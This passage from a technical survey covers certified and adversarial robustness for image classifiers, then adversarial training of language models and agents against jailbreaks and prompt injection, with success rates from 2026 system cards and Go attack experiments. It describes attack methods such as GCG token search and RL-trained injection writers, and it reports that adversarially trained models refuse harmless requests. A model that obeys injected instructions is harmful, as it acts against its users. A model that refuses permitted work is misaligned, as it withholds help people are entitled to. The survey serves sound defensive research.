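The teacher has to be robust. With an ordinarily trained teacher at 2/255, the student kept its clean accuracy of 81.5%, but its certified accuracy was only 62.5%, lower than without a teacher. At 8/255, the gain in certified accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance.

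*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from June 2026, uses the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Its method, AD-CERT, keeps the IBP term of MTL-IBP's loss and replaces the attack term with the divergence between the teacher's prediction on the clean image and the student's prediction on the attacked one. AD-CERT reached 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.7% and 35.8% at 8/255. Its gains in certified accuracy over the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet average 0.37 points, which is within the variation between seeds that Kaulen and colleagues measured.

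The same paper retrained De Palma's method with AD-CERT's settings and a different teacher, and got only 59.8% certified accuracy at 2/255. It acknowledges that more tuning might narrow the gap. De Palma's six runs varied little, so the higher figure is the better estimate of what the method can do.

Better tuning seems to help about as much as a teacher. One of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks, trained without a teacher, reached 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy at 2/255, almost the same as De Palma's students. On Tiny-ImageNet, their MTL-IBP network reached 39.8% clean and 30.7% certified accuracy, and the certified figure is higher than either distillation method achieved. These results are probably somewhat inflated by their larger search on the test images. Nobody seems to have combined a teacher with an equally thorough search.

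### The cost of verification

Certified training no longer needs hundreds of times as much computation as ordinary training, but verifying the trained network can take longer than training it. De Palma measured training and verification times on one graphics processor, limiting verification to 600 seconds per image, and estimated the total verification time from the first 500 test images.

| Dataset and budget | Training the teacher | Training the student | Verifying the student |
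|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.6 hours | 4.5 hours | 30 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 3 hours |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 10 hours | 15 hours | 77 hours |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 30 hours | 90 hours | 336 hours |

Verification takes ten times as long at 2/255 as at 8/255. At the smaller budget, α is low and a fast relaxation leaves more images for branch and bound to check. Branch and bound raises the share of images certified for the original MTL-IBP network from 51.4% to 63.2% at 2/255, but by less than one point at 8/255.

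Without branch and bound, the newer methods lose their lead in certified accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks using published recipes and verified them with CROWN alone. Certified accuracy was 53.2% for IBP, 50.1% for MTL-IBP and 46.3% for SABR. The newer networks were still about 12 points more accurate on clean images, but a system that has to certify each incoming image quickly would certify more of them with an IBP-trained network.

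During development, a shorter time limit saves most of the verification time. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 208 hours instead of 1,311, and nearly the same settings came out best. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of raising time limits to prove a few more images safe.

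### Certified losses without certificates

A developer who doesn't need proofs may still benefit from a certified loss. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma and Durand (2024) tuned a recent certified training method for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. The tuned method prevented catastrophic overfitting in one-step training, and in some settings it closed the gap to multi-step adversarial training.

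The form of these losses suggests why they discourage collapse. In a collapsed network, the one-step attack misses the points with high loss, but the IBP term is always at least as high as the worst loss in the ball, so even a small weight on it penalises the collapsed solution. De Palma and Durand also report limits to the approach. The weight needs tuning, because one large enough to make a network easy to certify lowers accuracy below what an uncertified network could keep.

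## What each route buys on the same task

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best adversarially trained network withstands AutoAttack on 73.7% of test images, while SortNet's certified accuracy is 40.4%. These networks differ in size, architecture and training data as well as in method, so the two figures aren't enough to choose between the methods. De Palma's teacher and student networks allow a cleaner comparison, because each pair shares the seven-layer CNN7 architecture and the same training images.

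### One architecture, trained both ways

The table's PGD rows show the teacher models, and the certified rows show the students, which were trained on the CC-IBP loss with some guidance from their teachers.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
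| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | PGD | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Certified | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

The last column covers only the first 500 test images because PGD-trained networks take so long to verify. This smaller sample is why the Tiny-ImageNet student's certified accuracy can be higher than its accuracy under AutoAttack. On the full test sets, the four certified networks reach 64.6%, 35.5%, 27.9% and 14.0%. The first 500 images are therefore a fair sample on CIFAR-10 but a poor one on ImageNet, where a random sample of 500 would hardly ever give 5.6% when the full test set gives 14.0%.

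At 8/255, choosing the certified network lowers clean accuracy by 23 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by about 5. At 2/255, the losses are only about 7 and 3 points, and the proofs cover nearly twice as many images.

On MNIST, certified training barely reduces clean accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also compares teachers and students that share the CNN7 architecture. At ε = 0.3, its student had 98.9% clean accuracy, compared with the teacher's 99.4%, and 94.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 93.8%. The verifier certified the student on 94.0% of images. It certified the teacher on none of the ten images tested, but ten is a very small sample, and a network that could be certified on a quarter of images would still produce that result about 6% of the time.

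### What 0% certified means

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so a network with a certified accuracy of 0.0% may still withstand attacks on some images. As far as anyone has shown, the true robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network at 8/255 could be anywhere from 0% to 41.6%. For the certified network, the range is 35.5% to 36.8%. An older certified network on RobustBench has an even narrower range, with 32.2% proved and 32.6% under AutoAttack.

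The PGD-trained network's true robust accuracy is probably near the top of its range. Salman and colleagues used an exact solver on a small PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.03 and proved that nearly all the images that had survived PGD were safe. Since 2017, stronger attacks have lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only a couple of points. A new attack would have to lower the accuracy of De Palma's PGD-trained network by more than six points to bring it below the 35.5% proved for the certified one. A drop that large would be surprising for a plain adversarially trained classifier with no sign of gradient masking.

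So adversarial training very likely gives fewer errors under attack and far fewer without one. But the owner of the certified network can tell which of its answers are safe. An accuracy of 41.6% under AutoAttack is an average over test images, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could have changed the answer for a particular new image.

The Tiny-ImageNet teacher is an exception among the PGD-trained networks, with 17.4% certified. Its small budget can't fully explain this, because the ImageNet teacher has the same budget and 0.0% certified. De Palma penalised the sum of the absolute weights in all the teachers, and the penalty for this one was five times the next strongest. Smaller weights give tighter bounds, so the penalty may have made the network easier to verify. This is only a guess, because there are just four teachers and they also differ in dataset and budget.

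### Why the records are further apart

The best certified accuracy for a CNN7 at 8/255 is 35.8%, almost 38 points below the adversarial training record. In De Palma's pair, the PGD network's accuracy under AutoAttack is only about six points higher than the certified network's certified accuracy. The remaining 32 points or so come from differences in architecture, size, data and training recipe.

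CNN7 is an awkward choice for adversarial training. Researchers chose it because it suits certified training, and a small residual network trained with PGD and weight averaging reaches 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on the same 50,000 images. On Tiny-ImageNet, De Palma tried an 18-layer residual network as the teacher. It trained for less than a third as many epochs as the CNN7 teacher but had higher accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, at 40.0% compared with 36.1%. The certified student did no better with the more accurate teacher.

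The record network, which is far larger and also trained on synthetic images, goes much further in the same direction. Nobody can verify a network of that size at 8/255, so the gap between the records is partly due to the limits of verifiers.

A developer might prefer a network between these two kinds, such as one with 70% clean accuracy and proofs for a fifth of the images, but little published guidance exists for this. To save computation, Kaulen and colleagues kept their search away from settings with high clean accuracy and very low certified accuracy, where SABR and MTL-IBP turn into adversarial training.

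### Certificates from the architecture

A different kind of certified network needs no verifier. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for a network whose L is known. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin M, and the attacker's budget limits the Euclidean (ℓ₂) length of the perturbation, no perturbation shorter than

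$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can change the answer. For an ℓ∞ budget, 2 replaces √2. With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 2.5 for the top two classes, the certified ℓ₂ distance is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. Computing it takes one forward pass.

Every ordinary ReLU network is Lipschitz too, but its constant is unknown, and multiplying its layers' constants usually gives a uselessly large bound. Designers therefore build each layer to have a constant of 1, for instance by keeping its weight matrix orthogonal, which preserves lengths, so that the product is also 1. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary 56-layer residual network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's margin was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network's certificate guaranteed its prediction within a distance of 0.24.

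Most recent work on these networks uses ℓ₂ budgets, customarily 36/255. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 0.65/255. Changing every value by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, gives a perturbation with an ℓ₂ length of about 1.74, twelve times the ℓ₂ budget. However, an attacker with the ℓ₂ budget could change a single value by 36/255, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Accuracies under the two budgets are therefore not comparable.

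Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report the current figures for CIFAR-10 under ℓ₂ budgets.

| Weights | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

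Without generated images, the larger network was better on clean images but worse at the two larger distances, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding generated images to the same 256-million-weight network raised certified accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Certified networks can therefore benefit from scale and synthetic data much as adversarially trained ones do, as long as the proof still takes little compute. Each added image helps less, though. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

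On ImageNet, LipNeXt's network with two billion weights has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 36/255. A version trained for a budget of 1.0 has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. Both versions of LipNeXt are still well below ordinary ImageNet networks on clean images, where accuracy often exceeds 80%.

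SortNet applies the idea to the ℓ∞ norm, and De Palma notes that generated images further improve its results at 8/255. That advantage doesn't carry over to larger datasets with smaller perturbations. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, SortNet has 25.7% clean and 18.2% certified accuracy, far below De Palma's student model.

Transformers are harder to certify because attention multiplies its input by other parts of the same input, so no single constant bounds how fast its output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, even with modified attention, that has certificates at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

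### Certificates from a vote

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including one too large to verify. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two labels have probabilities p_A and p_B under the noise, the answer cannot change within an ℓ₂ distance of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

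where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the distance is 0.64.

The program has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label and the designer accepts an error rate of 0.1%. The sample then shows only that p_A is at least 0.993, which limits the certified distance to about 2.5σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is about 3.2σ, so ten times the computation extends the distance by less than a third.

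Researchers have applied smoothing to ImageNet for years. Hu and colleagues point out that it needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, so most evaluations use at most 1,000 test images. They consider even an error rate below 0.1% unacceptable where security requires certainty. That seems too strict as a general rule, since few real systems have any other component that reliable. The amount of computation is a more practical objection for a service that has to answer quickly.

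### Outside the trained budget

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their networks at budgets smaller and larger than the training budget. At smaller budgets, accuracy was the same or higher. At larger ones, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell gradually, while the MNIST network's fell sharply just past 0.3. They suspected that the sharp drop came from the thresholding filters, which may be tuned to exactly that budget. A threshold just high enough to remove a change of 0.3 from a dark pixel lets a slightly larger change through.

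Certificates carry over to other norms, but the guarantee is much weaker. A perturbation with an ℓ₂ length of at most 8/255 can't change any single value by more than 8/255, so an ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 also covers ℓ₂ perturbations up to that length, which is less than a quarter of the customary ℓ₂ budget. In the other direction, an ℓ₂ certificate for 36/255 on CIFAR-10 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.65/255.

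Empirical robustness to other norms can also be misleading. PGD with an ℓ₂ budget of 4.5 found hardly any adversarial examples for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, although changes that large can turn one digit into another. An attack that did not use gradients was much more effective, but the network still resisted ℓ₂ attacks better than an ordinary network.

For changes outside any small ball, such as the rotations that Tramèr and colleagues tried on MNIST digits, neither method gives any assurance.

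Models score much lower on robustness when tested against several kinds of attack than against one. According to Talluri, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models in MultiRobustBench against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging combination, the models did worse than random guessing, though some of that drop may come from the strongest settings rather than the variety of attacks. In Talluri's own 2026 tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below the average across norms. Talluri is a single independent researcher using a self-built tool, so the exact figure needs confirmation, but some gap is to be expected in models trained against one norm.

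One response is to keep training a model as new attacks appear. Talluri reports that a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues, tested on more than 100 attack combinations, preserved more of a model's robustness to earlier attacks as the model learned to resist new ones. The method still offers no guarantee against a type of attack not included in training.

### Attacks on the certificate

A program that issues certificates may not correctly implement the theorem behind them. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues wrote a formally verified certifier for Lipschitz networks and found exploitable flaws in the reference code of an existing method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ₂ distance of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

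The power method, a common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an estimate that is too small and a certified distance that is too large. If the estimate were 5% too low in each of 20 layers, the product would be 36% of the true value, and the certified distance would be almost three times what can be guaranteed. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid this.

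Low-precision arithmetic is another concern. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and approximate updates, and restores exact orthogonality only once per epoch. Brau and colleagues warn that its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Verifiers based on relaxations also have faults, and Talluri cites SoundnessBench, which exposed bugs in three established ones.

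A certificate guarantees only that the label won't change within the perturbation budget, so a correct certificate can accompany a wrong label. An attacker who ignores the budget can look for a large but natural-looking change that moves the image deep into the wrong class. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this in *Breaking Certified Defenses*, using changes that were smooth and similar across the colour channels, so that the results looked like the same pictures under different lighting. The networks mislabelled these images, and the certifiers issued certificates for the wrong labels.

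### Choosing between them

Adversarial training is the better default for minimizing errors, because it is more accurate on clean images and very probably under attack too. Certified training makes sense when the perturbation budget is small and the owner needs to know that a particular answer is safe. If the system has to certify each image as it arrives, a Lipschitz network is the most practical choice, since branch and bound may take minutes per image.

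The table uses CIFAR-10 figures. The CNN7 rows are De Palma's networks. Their certified accuracy is measured on the full test set, and their training time includes the teacher's where there is one.

| Attacker | Method | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD training, CNN7 | None; 41.6% under AutoAttack | 78.2% | 0.6 hours of training |
| White-box, ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD-based training, record network | None; 73.7% under AutoAttack | 93.7% | About 1.4 × 10²¹ operations |
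| White-box, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Certified training, CNN7 | Proof for 35.5% | 55.1% | 5 hours of training, 3 of verification |
| White-box, ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | Proof for 40.4% | 54.8% | One forward pass per certificate |
| White-box, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Certified training, CNN7 | Proof for 64.6% | 81.6% | 5 hours of training, 30 of verification |
| White-box, ℓ₂, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million weights | Proof for 81.7% | 92.7% | One forward pass per certificate |
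| White-box, ℓ₂ | Randomised smoothing | Proof with a small chance of error | Depends on the classifier and the noise | Thousands of forward passes per image |
| Transfer attacks from public models only, ℓ∞, 8/255 | PubDef | None; 88.6% under the best of 264 attacks | 96.1% | As much as 26 epochs of white-box training |

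## Adversarial training of language models and game-playing systems

Text has no counterpart to the budget ε that limits changes to an image. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so researchers have no agreed distance within which two prompts count as the same. They instead choose a kind of change, such as rephrasing the prompt or adding a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and generates.

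Tokens also make the inner maximisation harder. An attack can change a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but it can only swap a token for a different one. It can use the gradient only to choose which replacements to try, and then has to run the model on each of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible strings of ten tokens.

In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give a harmful answer that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a model acting for a user follows instructions that someone else has hidden in a web page or an email. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. For jailbreaks, another model usually judges whether an answer is harmful.

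### An objective for refusals

The min-max objective carries over, except that the attacker now aims for a particular harmful answer. Several methods use versions of a loss with three parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid \hat x)\;+\;\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid \hat x)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

Here x̂ is a harmful request after the attack has changed it, and x′ is an ordinary request with a good answer y′. The first term makes a refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. Without the third term, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything, much as Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks gave every image the same label.

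### Training on prompts found by search

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful requests and a training method called R2D2. R2D2 finds its attack prompts with GCG, a gradient-guided search over tokens. Finding one GCG prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100 processor, far too long to repeat for every training example.

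R2D2 therefore carries attacks over from one batch to the next, an idea taken from Shafahi and colleagues' free adversarial training. It keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each training step it draws eight, improves them with five search steps against the current model, and updates the model. It resets a fifth of the pool every 50 training steps to keep the prompts varied.

R2D2 training took 16 hours on eight A100s. The GCG attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, the usual robust model at the time. These figures compare two different models rather than one model before and after training. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG.

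Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that an adversarially trained model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, as the harmful requests in its training data were. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The loss of helpfulness looked small on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, where the model scored 6.0 and a comparable ordinary model scored 6.5. Standard knowledge tests did not detect the problem because they usually leave out the formatting that marks a text as a conversation.

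### Perturbing embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues ran PGD on these numbers, which avoids the search over tokens. The attack takes ten steps and can move each token's embedding by up to a set Euclidean distance, usually 5–10% of the average embedding's length. The perturbed embeddings generally match no real token, so a user could not enter them as text. The method relies on resistance to these embeddings carrying over to attacks made of real tokens.

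One such attack takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for an R2D2 update. Over a whole training run, they report at least 299 times fewer passes, but this assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratio to about 75. The difference in processor time is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which compares several of these methods, reports 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for embedding training. Nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take less time than backward ones and are easy to run in large batches.

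Xhonneux and colleagues tested two losses. CAT uses the three-part loss, and CAPO uses a preference loss that discourages departures from the original model and doesn't need ordinary requests for training. On the small model Phi-3-Mini, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 25% to 5% but left the success rate of PAIR, a natural-language attack, at 40%. CAPO cut both rates to zero. MT-Bench scores fell from 8.14 to 7.39 with CAT and 7.53 with CAPO, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 65% with CAT and 90% with CAPO.

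The perturbations caused the improvement, since the same training without them gave almost no robustness. A single attack step seemed to work as well as ten on another model, Gemma, but the only test of this used GCG, which relies on gradients, so gradient masking could explain part of the result.

Across several Gemma models, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99. The published p-value implies that there were only four models, so this is weak evidence that one can substitute for the other. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies the link mathematically, in a simplified model with a linear embedding. Training on short adversarial strings can also protect against quadratically longer ones, a related result that *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language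 Models* (2026) attributes to Fu and colleagues.

### Perturbing activations

In latent adversarial training, the attack changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) expected this to work better because later layers represent more abstract features. Their attack uses PGD to find changes that make the harmful answer likely. It perturbs four layers at once, each within its own Euclidean limit, and only at the positions of the prompt.

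They combined this with embedding perturbations. The combination took nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The combination used about 1/36 as many GPU-hours as R2D2.

On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and the success rate of the strongest attack tested fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. Refusal training without perturbations reduced these rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so it accounts for most of the improvement. No test used embedding perturbations alone on this model, so the contribution of the latent perturbations is unclear.

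Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Results were much worse on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals. *MixAT* reports that the original Llama 3 model answered 98.0% of them and the released latent-trained model only 63.6%.

### Combining text and embedding perturbations

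MixAT starts half of its attacks from an automatically rephrased request and the other half from the original. It then perturbs the request's embeddings, so training covers the regions around both realistic rephrased prompts and the originals.

The table shows *MixAT*'s results for Zephyr 7B. The third column gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of the tested attacks succeeded. Athalye and colleagues recommend the same worst-case measure for images.

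| Training | Estimated cost | Broken by at least one attack | XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 98.8% | 56.2% |
| R2D2 | $192 | 77.5% | 33.6% | 56.1% |
| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | $20 | 67.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Latent perturbations, stronger version | $8 | 52.5% | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Rephrased requests only | $9 | 77.5% | 94.0% | 56.4% |
| MixAT | $11 | 15.0% | 74.0% | 55.8% |
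| MixAT with some GCG prompts | $80 | 7.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% |

MixAT is the best of the low-compute methods here. The MMLU column measures knowledge and indicates little about unnecessary refusals, which were worse on larger models. With MixAT, at least one attack succeeded against Qwen2.5 32B on 7.5% of the requests, but the model answered only 47.2% of XSTest, down from 98.8%.

The worst-case rate on Llama 3 8B was 25.0% when attacks were generated during training and 52.5% when all the adversarial prompts came from the original model, as with a static source model for images.

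MixAT trains a small set of added weights, so a developer can weaken the defence after training by multiplying these weights by a constant. Constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of helpfulness. This scaling gives some of the control that β gives in TRADES, without retraining.

These figures are rough. A measured rate of 15% on 40 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 29%. Different groups also get very different results for the same model. PAIR's measured success rate against the R2D2 model is 7.5% in *MixAT* and 60% in Xhonneux and colleagues' results.

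### What size and computation buy

Published attack success rates depend on how much computation the attacker used. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues varied the attacker's computation, the defender's computation and the model's size. They mostly studied classifiers, such as spam filters, because a successful attack on a classifier is easy to define. The Pythia models they used ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

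Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to below 20% on the largest, but on spam it rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found no correlation between size and robustness within families of chat models, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that any benefit of size varies with the type of attack.

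Adversarial training worked at every model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike accuracy on clean images. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more total computation, because each round required more.

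To compare the two sides, they measured how much computation A an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. On a logarithmic plot the relationship is roughly a straight line, so

$$A \propto D^{\,s}.$$

For every model size studied, s was below 1, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. With s = 0.5, for example, a defender who doubles D forces the attacker to use only 1.41 times as much computation. If s were 1, the attacker would have to double its computation too.

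Increasing model size raised the computation needed for attack relative to defence across the range. If that continues, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it. This is a long extrapolation from small classifiers, and it assumes that the defender trains against the right attack. Models of all sizes trained on adversarial text at the end of a prompt gained little protection against such text at the beginning. When the text came only slightly earlier than in training, the larger models kept most of their robustness.

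### Training agents against prompt injection

Training against prompt injection is less likely to make a model unhelpful than training against jailbreaks, because the correct response to an injection is to carry on with the user's task, not to refuse.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5. Google wrote many simulated conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and has access to private information, then used automated attacks to produce thousands of injections that succeeded in these conversations. It ran the model with an added warning, kept the answers that completed the user's request and ignored the injection, and trained the model to give such answers without the warning. It also used reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour.

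The table gives success rates for three automated attacks. Each attack optimised its injections against the model it targeted. Google used the email tool in training but held out the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
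| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Some of the change may come from other differences between the two models, since Gemini 2.5 is also more capable. Google notes that better instruction-following can make a model easier to attack.

Prompt injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. A fixed test that reused those injections would therefore have overstated Gemini 2.5's robustness, as fixed tests often did for image defences.

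Google reports no general loss of capability, but its evidence is a leaderboard score similar to those of other leading models. A comparison with the same model trained without the injections would be more convincing. In one case, the warning alone was more effective than the training. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar task was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But a warning against revealing private information can also stop users from sharing it when they want to, and Google suspects that the warning fits this simple test too closely.

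*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more automated process that OpenAI used for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. The attacking model can test each injection on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's reasoning before revising the injection. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently work and repeats the process. The attacking model thus generates attacks for training, as PGD does for images. By December 2025, all Atlas users had an agent trained this way. OpenAI gave no success rates and said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

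### Current rates

Developers published more figures in 2026, mainly in the system cards that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and also covered Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for Opus 5, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's result from October.

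| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.0%; 2.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, before safeguards | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
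| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of hidden instructions | 2.9% |

Only the two results on Gray Swan's test are directly comparable. The others differ in task, number of attempts and safeguards, and none of them isolates the effect of adversarial training. Anthropic has since released more capable models, including Claude Fable 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) introduced in September.

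Low success rates still leave some risk. Attacks that failed in all 129 scenarios could still have a true success rate of up to 2.3% in similar ones. If each attack has a 2.9% chance of success, an agent that encounters 24 independent attacks has about an even chance of obeying at least one. The programmer Willison (2026) thinks that training has made injections much harder, but still advises against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

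### The Go experiments

In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. It exploited KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones, a mistake that amateurs easily learn to avoid. The attack succeeded even though robustness should be easier to achieve in Go, where the rules limit what an attacker can do, the best programs play far better than people, and resisting an opponent doesn't conflict with playing well.

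Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of training games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training an attacker against the current program and then training the program against that attacker. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to see whether the architecture caused the weakness.

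They then trained new attackers that could query each defended program but not see its weights. The table includes the number of search visits the defender made before each move, since more search generally makes the defender harder to beat. About 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
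| Attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks used in training. After nine rounds, the program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier attackers, given enough search. But the new attacker that won 81% of games had used less than 5% as much computation as the program. More search helped against this attacker, reducing its win rate to 4% at 4,096 visits. The attacker that still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits had used 26% as much computation as the program.

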